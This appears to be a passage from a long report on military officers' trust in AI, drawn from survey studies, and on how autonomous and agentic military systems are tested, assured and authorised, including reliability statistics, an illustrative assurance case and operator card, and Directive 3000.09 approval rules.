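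| Attribute | Baseline | Compared with | Effect, 0–1 scale | Effect in points, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | 0–2 | Highest level | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Autonomy | Shared with a human | Full | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
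| Purpose | Strikes | Protection | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Mission contribution | Medium | High | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The effect for protection is the least certain, since it passes only the loose 10 per cent significance test. The effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. So +0.11 doesn't mean that 11 per cent more officers came to trust the system.

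Civilian deaths lowered trust far more than any other factor. If the effects add up, maximum precision, international regulation, a high mission contribution and a switch from strikes to intelligence collection would together raise trust by 0.32, about as much as the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it. Saving soldiers affected trust less than civilian deaths did, no matter how many soldiers a system saved. Officers also gave lower ratings to systems that killed more than 20 to 22 civilians, regardless of their contribution to the mission. One officer rejected any system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

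That ranking partly reflects how Lushenko built the survey. Casualties varied at least a hundredfold between the lowest and highest levels, while precision started at "moderate", so casualties had more room to affect the ratings. The officers also learned the death toll before they rated the system. Before a strike, a commander has only an estimate of the death toll, and an operator deciding whether to accept a label may not have an estimate at all.

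The +0.11 probably understates the effect of precision for a related reason. The computer randomly chose precision and casualties separately, so a highly precise system was as likely to kill hundreds of civilians as an imprecise one. The estimate therefore measures how much precision raised officers' trust with casualties held constant. In practice, better precision should also prevent some of those deaths, which should increase trust further.

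One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Before writing that figure into a contract, a programme office would have to ask whether the officer meant the share of launchers found or the share of "launcher" labels that were correct. These two measures differed widely in the earlier example of a launcher detector on patrol.

Officers trusted AI more when it shared control with humans than when it was fully autonomous (marginal means of 0.68 and 0.59, respectively) or manually operated. They were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes, a combination with an estimated effect of −0.12. For some officers, no level of accuracy would be enough. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI would be a large part of the future.

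Lushenko stresses international oversight, and some officers said they wanted a check on compliance with international as well as US law. But the difference between the ratings for international regulation (marginal mean 0.67) and US regulation (0.66) was not statistically significant, so officers seem to have wanted some regulation more than a particular regulator. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also reported more trust (+0.14, again only at the 10 per cent level). Lushenko did not randomise this opinion, so the result can't show that congressional approval would raise trust.

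Neither the platform nor other countries' use of the technology made a reliable difference. A few officers worried that if China had adopted a system, China might also have found ways to counter it.

Lushenko concludes that service members can be sceptical of working with AI, but the officers were hardly hostile to it. Of the marginal means he discusses, only the one for the highest civilian casualties (0.47) is below the midpoint of the scale. Even full autonomy scored 0.59, or 3.4 out of 5.

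### Cadets accept more error

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets gave over 4,000 ratings. Lushenko reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

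Cadets who accept more errors for a larger gain may be following the logic of the earlier threshold rule rather than overtrusting the system. Under that rule, a larger gain from correct advice justifies relying on a less accurate system. If B rises from 1 to 5 while C stays at 9 and H at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.68. A survey that states each system's precision can't detect overtrust, because it measures which risks people will accept, not how well they judge reliability. Cadets may also set C too low because few of them have had to live with a mistaken strike.

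Lushenko discusses generational differences with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke in the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Sparrow, who has studied cadets' attitudes with Lushenko, warns against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers, since being used to a technology can make people less critical of it. Henschke adds that differences in trust between generations don't show whether a system deserves to be trusted.

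### Support without trust

Officers may also back a system they don't trust. In October 2023, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two war colleges (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Each officer read one scenario, in which AI was used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a scenario without those details. Officers' trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the comparison group when machines oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5 per cent lower when humans did. When AI would direct soldiers on the battlefield under machine oversight, officers supported adopting it significantly more than they trusted it.

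Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike. In the podcast he attributed this to military culture, since senior leaders describe AI as decisive for keeping an advantage over adversaries. The explanation is plausible, although the experiment didn't test it. If he is right, the usage figures that the DoD's January 2026 strategy ties to funding could rise even in units whose officers have serious doubts about AI.

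Competition with other countries may affect support more than trust. In the second experiment, officers who thought the United States had to follow other countries in adopting AI tended to report more trust. But when the conjoint experiment randomised which country had adopted a system, trust barely changed. The officers' fear of falling behind may simply go together with a favourable view of AI.

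### Experts and European officers

A small survey from March 2023 shows that research on autonomous teammates was still at an early stage. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a simulated task for studying teams of people and AI, modeled on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a US plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services. All twelve experts who completed the survey had military backgrounds and worked for Sonalysts, the company doing the research.

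The experts thought an unclassified task could substitute for a military one if it made teams process a lot of incoming data to reach complex decisions. They also wanted several linked teams and many ways to communicate, including speech and text. These conditions make sense for a trust experiment, because an operator making one calm decision may behave quite differently from one handling six reports at once. But five of the twelve gave some version of "I don't know" when asked how the command teams were structured. The experts' answers are useful for designing a simulation, but they provide little evidence of what operators in general need from an AI teammate.

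The British study that Lushenko cites as a sign that his findings on AI may hold across countries doesn't measure officers' trust in AI. *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) studied senior officers at the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College and concerns technology that raises a person's physical or mental performance above normal human limits. Its nine focus groups and 43 survey participants assessed ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and compliance with international law, some of which also matter for AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) does address AI in British battlefield command. Its interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading AI adoption identified technological limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies among the main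 difficulties.

The Finnish evidence is closer to the decision an operator faces. Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, or 69 per cent of those invited. Asked whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield, many said they could if testing was sufficient, the system had proved reliable in practice and they could understand how it worked. Many also wanted a human to interpret the picture. Several insisted that a person must always be responsible for the use of lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous machines but not to soldiers.

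Respondents had to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. Their answers therefore show what officers want once the legal questions are settled, whereas the officers in Lushenko's study had to weigh regulation alongside other factors.

### How far stated trust can guide a buyer

None of these surveys gives a reliable figure for a whole force. Lushenko calls his officers a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and says they don't represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. The officers are also closer to the commanders who authorise systems than to the operators who use them. Their wish for regulation and lawful use is good evidence of the assurance people at that level want, but an operator at a surveillance console may care more about whether she can check a label in ten seconds.

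It is also unclear which decisions the officers had in mind. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions in his 2026 paper, but as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield in his 2024 article. The scenario described a new military technology in a war, which fits the battlefield interpretation better. He argues that similar concerns probably apply at every level, but suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios.

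His data also predate the wide use of generative AI in military operations. "Precision" makes sense for a program that labels vehicles, because someone can later check whether a vehicle labeled as a launcher was one. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that trust based on reliability suits such programs, but that generative AI used for intelligence analysis and planning poses a different challenge. There may be no single correct plan to compare a draft with.

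Opinions have also shifted, and by autumn 2025 most of the Finnish responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, often on the grounds that limits would give an adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on a course whose membership changes, so different students may account for part of the shift. Still, a buyer shouldn't treat attitudes from October 2023 as a fixed requirement.

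The largest gap is between what people say and what they do. When Lushenko repeated a scenario, 87 per cent of the officers' answers matched. But his attentiveness test allowed at most ten minutes for the survey, little more than a minute per system, and nobody's life depended on the answers. He acknowledges that the survey left out the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also defines trust as a decision to use a technology, which is close to reliance, but he measured it with ratings. Automation-bias experiments, and questionnaires given to soldiers after they have used a real system, come closer to the operator's situation. Conjoint results are most useful earlier, when a programme office is deciding which properties to specify and what to ask commanders and lawyers.

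### Which concerns a specification can answer

Nearly every concern the officers raised has one part that engineers can specify and test, and another that someone with legal or command authority has to decide.

| Concern | What engineers can specify and test | What law, command or accountability must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Error rates for each task and condition, including how often a positive label is right | How much error is acceptable for a particular use |
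| Human control | A working veto and enough time to use it | Who must approve an action and who answers for it |
| Lethal use | Software limits on which functions a unit can switch on | Whether the unit may use AI for strikes |
| Civilian casualties | Estimated harm from misidentification and weapon effects | Whether the expected harm is lawful and the mission justifies it |
| Soldiers saved and mission contribution | Results compared with the unit's existing method | How much risk the benefit justifies |
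| Understandable operation | Whether typical users can explain the system's limits after training | What training operators must complete before using it |
| Enemy countermeasures | Performance under deception and jamming | When to withdraw a system that an enemy has learned to defeat |
| Regulation and oversight | Records that let an inspector reconstruct a decision | Which rules apply and who enforces them |

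The split matters for civilian casualties. The officer who would trade civilian lives for at least as many soldiers' lives was stating a personal limit, whereas the law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Engineers can improve the estimate of harm, but an accuracy threshold can't determine whether that harm is excessive.

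Accountability also depends on engineering. Even if the law is clear about who should answer for a result, an investigator needs a record of what users did to tell whether an operator accepted a wrong label, overruled a correct one or never saw the label. The NGC2 prototype lacked such a record, according to the Army memo.

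## What testing can and cannot tell an operator

Many of the officers' concerns come down to figures that only testing can supply, such as how often a "launcher" label is right. The fullest public account of how to get them is the Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025, which advises government teams that test autonomous vehicles, aircraft and vessels during development. Testers measure a system's trustworthiness rather than people's trust in it, and a test programme should establish three things:

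- the conditions and scenarios in which it performs effectively;
- those in which it is ineffective, unreliable, unsafe or vulnerable;
- those in which its performance is uncertain.

A test report can easily leave out conditions in which the system's performance is uncertain, but the operator at the surveillance console needs to know about them, because a label looks the same on her screen whether or not anyone has tested the system in those conditions. A useful report on her console might list clear daylight, dust and a jammed radio link under separate headings. She could then accept labels in clear daylight, check them in dust, and treat any that arrive during jamming as guesses. A single pass mark for the whole system would not show her these differences.

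The guidebook does not cover pure decision aids like the console, but most of its method applies to them. The main difference is that a decision aid has no effect until someone acts on it, so a full test has to include the operator's response as well as the label.

### From the mission to a certified task

Testers of a conventional aircraft can assume that the pilot will notice a storm and fly round it. An autonomous aircraft has to do this itself, so its testers must also examine how it copes with combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy action and friendly forces. The guidebook estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations. It proposes alternating between cheap, rough tests of many conditions and expensive, realistic tests of a few.

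Testers start by breaking the mission down into tasks, the conditions for each task, and the decisions the system has to make. For the launcher mission, they would treat detecting a vehicle, classifying it, and keeping track of it behind a building as separate tasks. They would also put dusk and dust back into the requirement at this point, provided they join while officials are still writing it. How the system does a task may matter as well as whether it succeeds, for example if a drone finds every launcher by flying through the path of friendly helicopters.

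Testers next run a single component, such as the target detector and its camera, through very large batches of simulated scenes, often much faster than real time. They do this partly to rule out conditions where more trials would teach them little, such as clear air if the detector always succeeds in it, or thick fog if it always fails. The useful cases are those where a small change in haze or viewing angle changes the result, and software can search for them automatically. The team then runs realistic tests under the conditions it has chosen. If the results disagree with the simulation, the simulation probably contains a mistake, which the team has to correct before repeating the batch. If they agree, the team adds another component or a wider range of conditions and repeats the process.

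The process depends on a believable simulator, which can be as hard to build as the system under test. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) describes the simulator that the F-35 fighter programme needed for combat scenarios too dangerous or expensive to fly. The programme underestimated the work and abandoned its original design. The second version succeeded, but by the time it was ready the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the problems it exposed cost more to fix.

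Mixed trials, which testers call live, virtual and constructive, combine real and simulated people and equipment. In the live parts, real people use real equipment. In the virtual parts, real people operate simulated equipment, and in the constructive parts, both are simulated. For example, a real drone might fly over a range and evade simulated missiles while a real operator supervises it. Early trials are mostly simulated, and the team replaces simulated parts with real ones as the system matures. The team can also try the software on a cheaper aircraft first, starting with something as simple as a foam hobby plane. One purpose the guidebook lists for these trials is to give testers an early chance to check whether an operator's confidence follows the system's performance.

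Some faults can be found before a flight test. The guidebook describes a team preparing to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, the team worked through the ways a command could cause harm, such as by coming too late, lasting too long or not coming at all. It found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the handover between software and human. The procedures were ambiguous in places, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely might not have been safe. This is only one case, but the handover matters because that is when an operator is supposed to step in if the system fails.

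In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy by attacking the system with simulated forces and hostile software. The team studies how each successful attack would affect the mission and repeats the exercise as it learns more. The results depend on how well the testers guess what a real enemy would try. A clean result shows the operator that one team failed to break the system with the methods it had.

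Testers also need to know why a trial went wrong. The guidebook uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for tools inside the system that record what it perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached a decision. If the console misses a launcher, the record may show that the camera never resolved the vehicle, that the detector misclassified it as a lorry, or that later software discarded a correct detection. Each fault needs a different repair, and only some would recur in other conditions. According to the guidebook, these records may still not explain what a learned model did, and few resources exist for building the tools. The tools are also hard to add late, so a programme office has to ask the vendor for them early.

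At the end of the process, the guidebook favours certifying a system task by task over giving a single verdict, much as trainees earn one qualification at a time. The console might first be certified to point a camera in daylight, and later to identify launchers at dusk. Testers would withhold certification for use in dust until the results justified it. Certifying by task suits the operator's decision because the reliability she needs depends on what she does with the label. Testers still have to judge which scenarios to use and how to score complicated decisions.

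Units will also find uses that nobody certified. The US military bought the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A crew that improvises can see whether the new technique works. An autonomous system may have nobody watching closely enough to tell whether a new use works, so that use calls for new tests.

### How many trials are enough

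Suppose a system succeeds with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent. It will get through n trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. Testers who want to show, with confidence C, that reliability is at least R need enough trials to make a clean run unlikely for any worse system. They need

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which rearranges to n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

For 95 per cent confidence in 99 per cent reliability, n is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. The table applies the formula to some of the operator's earlier thresholds and to two round figures.

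| Reliability to show | Trials without failure (95% confidence) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | The label only points a camera |
| 95% | 59 | A wrong label wastes a scarce weapon |
| 99% | 299 | Round figure |
| 99.5% | 598 | A wrong label may kill bystanders |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | Round figure |

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system less than 99 per cent reliable would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being at least 99 per cent reliable.

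Good systems can also fail the requirement. One that is exactly 99 per cent reliable will fail at least once in 299 trials about 95 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of no failures in those trials, the vendor needs a system that is about 99.96 per cent reliable. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials instead of 299.

For the console, each trial in the table is one "launcher" label, and these labels are rare when only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. Measuring false alarms separately, on ordinary vehicles, would save little testing. If the console finds 95 per cent of launchers, it can mislabel only about one in 20,000 ordinary vehicles as a launcher and still have 99.5 per cent of its "launcher" labels correct. To show a false alarm rate that low, testers would have to run the console on about 62,000 ordinary vehicles without a single mistake.

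These results apply only to the conditions that the testers sampled. To show that the console is 99 per cent reliable in each of ten distinct conditions, the team needs 2,990 clean trials, 299 for each condition. If the team instead spread 299 trials evenly over all ten, a condition such as dust would get about 30, enough to show only about 90 per cent reliability. The 2,990 trials give 95 per cent confidence in each result separately, but a commander who wants 95 per cent confidence that all ten results hold at once needs up to 5,280.

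The trials must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong with video. A test set of 300 frames may show only 15 vehicles, in 20 frames each. A detector that recognises a vehicle in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same vehicle, the 300 frames are equivalent to roughly 300/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 29, independent trials. The vendor could truthfully report 300 correct results out of 300 but have evidence for only about 90 per cent reliability.

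Statisticians can reduce the number of trials needed by varying several conditions at once in a planned pattern, so that each trial provides information about all of them, and by combining new results with evidence from earlier tests. The guidebook recommends both methods. They save trials by assuming that performance in one condition is informative about performance in another, and for a learned model that assumption may be wrong. The Air Force's experimental targeting program did badly with data from a different sensor, and thousands more trials with the original sensor would not have predicted how badly.

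Another way to reduce the burden is runtime assurance, in which a simpler onboard program monitors the autonomous software and takes over if it is about to do something forbidden, such as leave its permitted airspace. The guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the autonomous software when testers have validated the monitor. But this works only for rules a simple program can check. The monitor can compare a position with a boundary, but it can't tell that an object labelled "launcher" is really a lorry, because a program that could do that would be the better detector. Preventing wrong labels, the operator's main worry, therefore still depends on the learned component.

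### When the system changes or chooses its own inputs

The formula applies only if every trial tests the same system, which may not be true after a software update. Repeating the 2,990 trials for each new commercial model within the DoD's 30-day deadline would require about 100 trials a day. Testers could easily run that many in a simulator but not on a test range, so faster updates make them rely more on simulators and on whoever checks them.

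Some systems also change between updates, so a test shows only how they behaved when it was run. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning in service and might start to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. Nobody may notice until it refuses to cross brown ground. According to the guidebook, a system can also gradually lose its training for rare but important situations if daily use never calls on it.

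Agents built on language models are harder still to test. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and decides which sources to consult and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders, and the department promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such promises in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. The practices rested on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which hold less well for agents.

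One assumption behind testing is that repeated trials come from the same stable process. With an agent, each step feeds the next, so small differences grow. Even if every step were independent and 99 per cent reliable, a 20-step task would succeed only 82 per cent of the time. Two staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans even if neither had made a mistake. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks many times and report how much the results vary.

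Testers also lose control of the inputs when an agent chooses its own sensors. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group and decides which sensors to query. If testers add jamming, the agent may turn to other sensors, so the testers can't easily tell whether a worse picture came from the jamming or from the agent's choice of sensors.

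The same agent keeps a memory from one watch to the next. An officer coming on duty can't tell which entries in that memory are observations and which are the agent's earlier guesses. The agent may also no longer behave as it did when it was tested, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version hasn't changed. Testers could wipe the memory before every trial, but crews want the agent partly because it remembers.

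Sorting cases into groups and testing one from each also becomes risky. Suppose an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit to another support area and, separately, withdrawing the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", and a tester who sampled only the maintenance move would conclude that the agent handles reassignments well. Changes in the agent's priorities are also hard to judge, because its output can look the same whether it responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

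Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record of testing methods does not support broad claims about how an agent will behave in service. They think testers can support narrower claims if the methods mature. Such a claim would be limited to a bounded mission and based on the steps the agent took as well as its final answer. It would also include limits that software enforces while the agent runs, and a measure of variation between runs. A planning cell might learn, for instance, that an agent limited to four named databases never sent a tasking order without approval in 299 runs, but it would know much less about whether the agent's plans were good.

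The study's conclusions rest on limited evidence. The researchers worked from public documents, so classified programmes may already have better methods. They inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and ran no experiments. The argument about memory is the hardest to dismiss, because a system that retains what it has seen differs from the one the testers examined. Only trials could show how much that difference matters in practice.

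### The cuts to the operational test office

Testers need to do more work to address these problems, but in 2025 the Pentagon reduced the office that oversees operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the services' test plans and results and gives independent assessments to Congress and the defence secretary. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth limited the office's staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, which he estimated would save more than $300 million a year. He justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces.

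The services still have their own test organisations, and the law still requires operational testing. But those organisations now get less oversight from people who do not answer to the service buying the system.

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin both used to direct the office, so they know its work well and have an obvious attachment to it. In a paper with John Robert of the Software Engineering Institute, they argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can assess it, and that cutting independent testing makes the problem worse. They cite a 2024 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the gap between fielding and testing was widening.

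They nevertheless take the case for speed seriously. Enemies change their tactics and jamming, so two years of testing may produce good evidence about a threat that no longer exists. The US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on its warships at sea in 2024. The Replicator drone programme awarded prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. Pentagon leaders also argue that a smaller workforce forces testers to innovate, and the services are trying out automated tests that would let fewer people do more testing.

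The operator's threshold for relying on a system also gives some support to fielding it quickly. In the earlier missile defence example, where acting alone usually fails, she should rely on advice that is right more than half the time. Five trials without an error are enough to show that with 95 per cent confidence, and months of extra testing would leave her with a worse alternative in the meantime. But if a wrong engagement could bring down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot's did, errors do more harm and more trials are needed. Urgency is a good reason to test less when the alternative is poor and mistakes are minor or easy to see, but a much weaker one when mistakes are serious and hard to see.

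One argument for independent testing is that a team with no stake in the schedule has less reason to choose easy conditions. Programme offices and contractors are under pressure to deliver, and Schmidt and Guertin write that they sometimes accept a greater risk of failure in the field to avoid delay or expense. Large joint exercises, which test how systems work together, are among the first tests to be cut back because they are expensive and easy to drop. Troops have found out too late that a drone couldn't link with a Navy ship, and that an AI guidance system failed under jamming.

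Schmidt and Guertin also doubt that automation can replace the lost staff yet. Many of the tools are still prototypes, and someone has to test them as rigorously as the weapons they assess. They recommend investing in shared simulators, automatic tests for every code change, and AI that generates test cases for human testers to review. They would also keep an independent director and train testers who understand both software and operations. They show that the office's work is growing while its staff shrinks, but they don't estimate how many people it needs, so they can't show that 46 is too few.

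One of its proposals, which would help both sides, is to let operational testers count sound evidence from developmental tests towards their own findings. If developmental testers had already run 200 trials without a failure, a team that needed 299 would have only 99 left to do. This is legitimate if the software version and the conditions match, and if the trials included typical users where users affect the result. Someone independent should decide whether they match, because the programme office benefits from a finding that they do.

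Speed and independence therefore conflict less than the dispute suggests. Independence depends on who chooses the test conditions and reports the failures, and an independent team with a good simulator can run tests overnight. The main constraint is having enough skilled people to design the trials and notice when the simulator is wrong.

Schmidt and Guertin also expect cuts in testing to slow the adoption of new systems, because troops will use equipment cautiously or not at all if they have little evidence that it works. This is plausible and fits the case of the warship captain who put off an AI-based update during the fighting with the Houthis, but the paper does not compare adoption of well-tested and poorly tested systems. It also presents the test office's approval as a source of confidence for troops, but approval alone could just as easily produce overtrust. An operator who knows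 only that her console passed may rely on it in dust, where it fails, and during jamming, where it hasn't been tested. To calibrate her trust, she needs the findings for each condition in a form she can use on a mission.

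## Assurance cases, authorisation and the documents operators receive

A commander who authorises a system seldom works through the test data, so someone first has to turn the results into an assurance case for a particular use. Engineers have long written such cases for safety and cybersecurity. Tate notes that several international standards bodies now prefer them for establishing that engineered systems and software are trustworthy.

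The Department of Defense guidebook recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems and describes a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. With the conditions of use and the remaining doubts added, a case has five parts:

- The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector finds at least 90 per cent of vehicles". The team breaks a large claim into subclaims until each is small enough to test.
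- The context is the task, conditions, users and software version that the claim covers.
- The evidence is whatever supports a subclaim, such as test results, simulations or design documents.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the claim if it proved true. The guidebook asks teams to write these down and either answer them or reduce the risk.

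The argument is easy to neglect. If a detector found 95 per cent of vehicles on a range in Arizona, the team has good evidence about that range, but the team still has to explain why the result should hold over Polish farmland, where the light, the ground and the vehicles are different. Extending the result from the range to the mission is a judgement, and a reviewer should examine that judgement first.

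According to Tate, a programme makes several decisions before fielding a system, and each decision needs its own assurance case. Before a first flight, a range safety officer needs to know that a drone will stay inside its airspace, but not whether it recognises lorries. The commander who sends it on patrol needs to know both.

Tate also argues for treating safety, security and performance together, because they affect one another in an autonomous system. For example, a security patch that slows a detector by two seconds may leave the operator too little time to check its output. In toasters and telephones, the factors behind each are mostly distinct, so separate specialists can handle them.

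Tate and the guidebook both recommend developing the assurance case alongside the system. A team that writes its claims first knows before any test flight that it will need crews from ordinary units. If it waits until the end, it can use only the tests that have already been run.

### A worked example

The following case is illustrative, and its figures are invented. An army wants to put a vehicle detector, version 2.3, on an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The software draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle, and the operator zooms in to see what is there. The assurance case's top claim is that the detector is reliable enough for daytime reconnaissance in open terrain.

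The team first has to define "reliable enough". A wrong box makes the operator spend a few seconds looking at something like a rock, so the team uses the earlier threshold for labels that only point a camera, which is that at least 75 per cent of boxes should contain a vehicle. The team also wants the detector to find at least 90 per cent of the vehicles in view. Both targets apply to summer daylight over farmland and grassland, at a height of 100 to 300 metres, with crews from ordinary reconnaissance units.

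| Subclaim | Evidence | What is missing or could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90 per cent of vehicles | It found 190 of 200 different vehicles on a range | It found only 13 of the 20 under camouflage netting |
| At least 75 per cent of boxes contain a vehicle | On flights over ordinary countryside, 102 of 120 boxes did | Vehicles may be scarcer where the unit will fly |
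| Ordinary crews use the boxes correctly | The vendor's pilots checked every box before reporting it | No crew from a reconnaissance unit has tried it |
| The operator can tell when the detector has stopped working | A warning appeared when testers cut the radio link | Nobody has tested a frozen picture |
| The unit flies the version that the testers flew | The installed software matches the tested copy | The vendor can still send updates remotely |

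If each vehicle and each box counts as an independent trial, the results give 95 per cent confidence that the detector itself finds at least 91 per cent of vehicles and, separately, 95 per cent confidence that at least 78 per cent of its boxes are correct. Both figures meet the required standard.

The defeaters weaken the case. If the unit patrols an area with half as many vehicles but just as many rocks and sheds, the 102 correct boxes fall to 51 while the 18 wrong ones remain. Then 51 of 69 boxes are correct, or 74 per cent, which is just under the threshold. Netting is a bigger problem. The detector missed 7 of the 20 netted vehicles but only 3 of the other 180, so the average of 95 per cent describes neither group, and an enemy who expects drones will use nets.

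The largest gap is in the row about crews. The vendor's pilots know the software and are not under fire. A tired crew might start reporting the software's boxes without checking them, and errors that were harmless when a box only pointed a camera would then enter intelligence reports. No number of extra flights by the vendor would show whether crews would do this.

The authority can ask for more evidence, narrow the claim or accept the risk. Here it might narrow the claim to summer conditions and to pointing the camera, have the vendor's remote updates switched off, and require a supervised trial with a reconnaissance crew before the drone goes on patrol. It should be careful when judging how much doubt remains overall. If an approver is 95 per cent sure of each of five subclaims and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent. The guidebook lists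 the difficulty of judging overall confidence as one of the method's limitations.

### The operator's card

Assume the crew trial goes well. The operator doesn't need the argument or the confidence calculations, but she does need everything in the case that would change what she does. An illustrative card might read:

| Vehicle detector | Operator's card (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Software covered | Version 2.3 only. If the screen shows another number, this card does not apply. |
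| Approved use | Pointing the camera at possible vehicles, in summer daylight, over open ground, from 100 to 300 metres. |
| Not approved | Identifying a type of vehicle. Choosing targets. Declaring an area clear. |
| What to expect | About 17 boxes in 20 contain a vehicle, fewer where traffic is light. |
| Known failures | Misses about one vehicle in three under netting. Mistakes rocks with long shadows for vehicles. |
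| Never tested | Snow, dust, jamming. |
| Warning signs | The clock on the video stops. Boxes stay still while the camera moves. Three boxes in a row are empty. |
| What to do then | Switch the boxes off and search with the camera. Record the time and place, and tell the unit's drone officer. |
| Every time | Look inside each box before reporting it. |

The warning about three empty boxes is based on the test results. If 15 per cent of boxes are wrong and the errors are independent, any given three boxes in a row will all be wrong about one time in 300, so such a run suggests that conditions have changed. Errors may cluster in a field of boulders, which would make false alarms more common, but a false alarm here does little harm.

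The card lists untested conditions separately from known failures, as a useful test report would. It also rules out using an absence of boxes to report that a valley is empty. The top claim seems to allow this use because "reconnaissance" includes such reports, but nobody tested how safely a crew could draw that conclusion.

Each line of the card should cite an entry in the assurance case, so that whoever changes the evidence knows which line to rewrite. Without that link, operators soon can't tell whether the card is up to date.

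### Who must approve use

Whether a senior official has to see the case depends mostly on what the detector is attached to. The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It excludes unarmed platforms, so the reconnaissance drone follows ordinary acquisition and testing rules instead.

The directive classes an armed drone with the same detector as a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator selects each target. This category includes systems that cue potential targets to operators. The drone needs rigorous testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and operator training in its limits, but it does not need special approval by senior officials.

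If the drone can select and attack targets without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon and normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Some weapons are exempt, notably operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attack.

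Before fielding, the three officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including enemy action;
- the interface shows the system's status and gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
- operators and commanders have training and procedures that explain the system's capabilities and limitations;
- someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the use that could cause failures;
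- engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have completed a review.

An approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier review no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification of such waivers.

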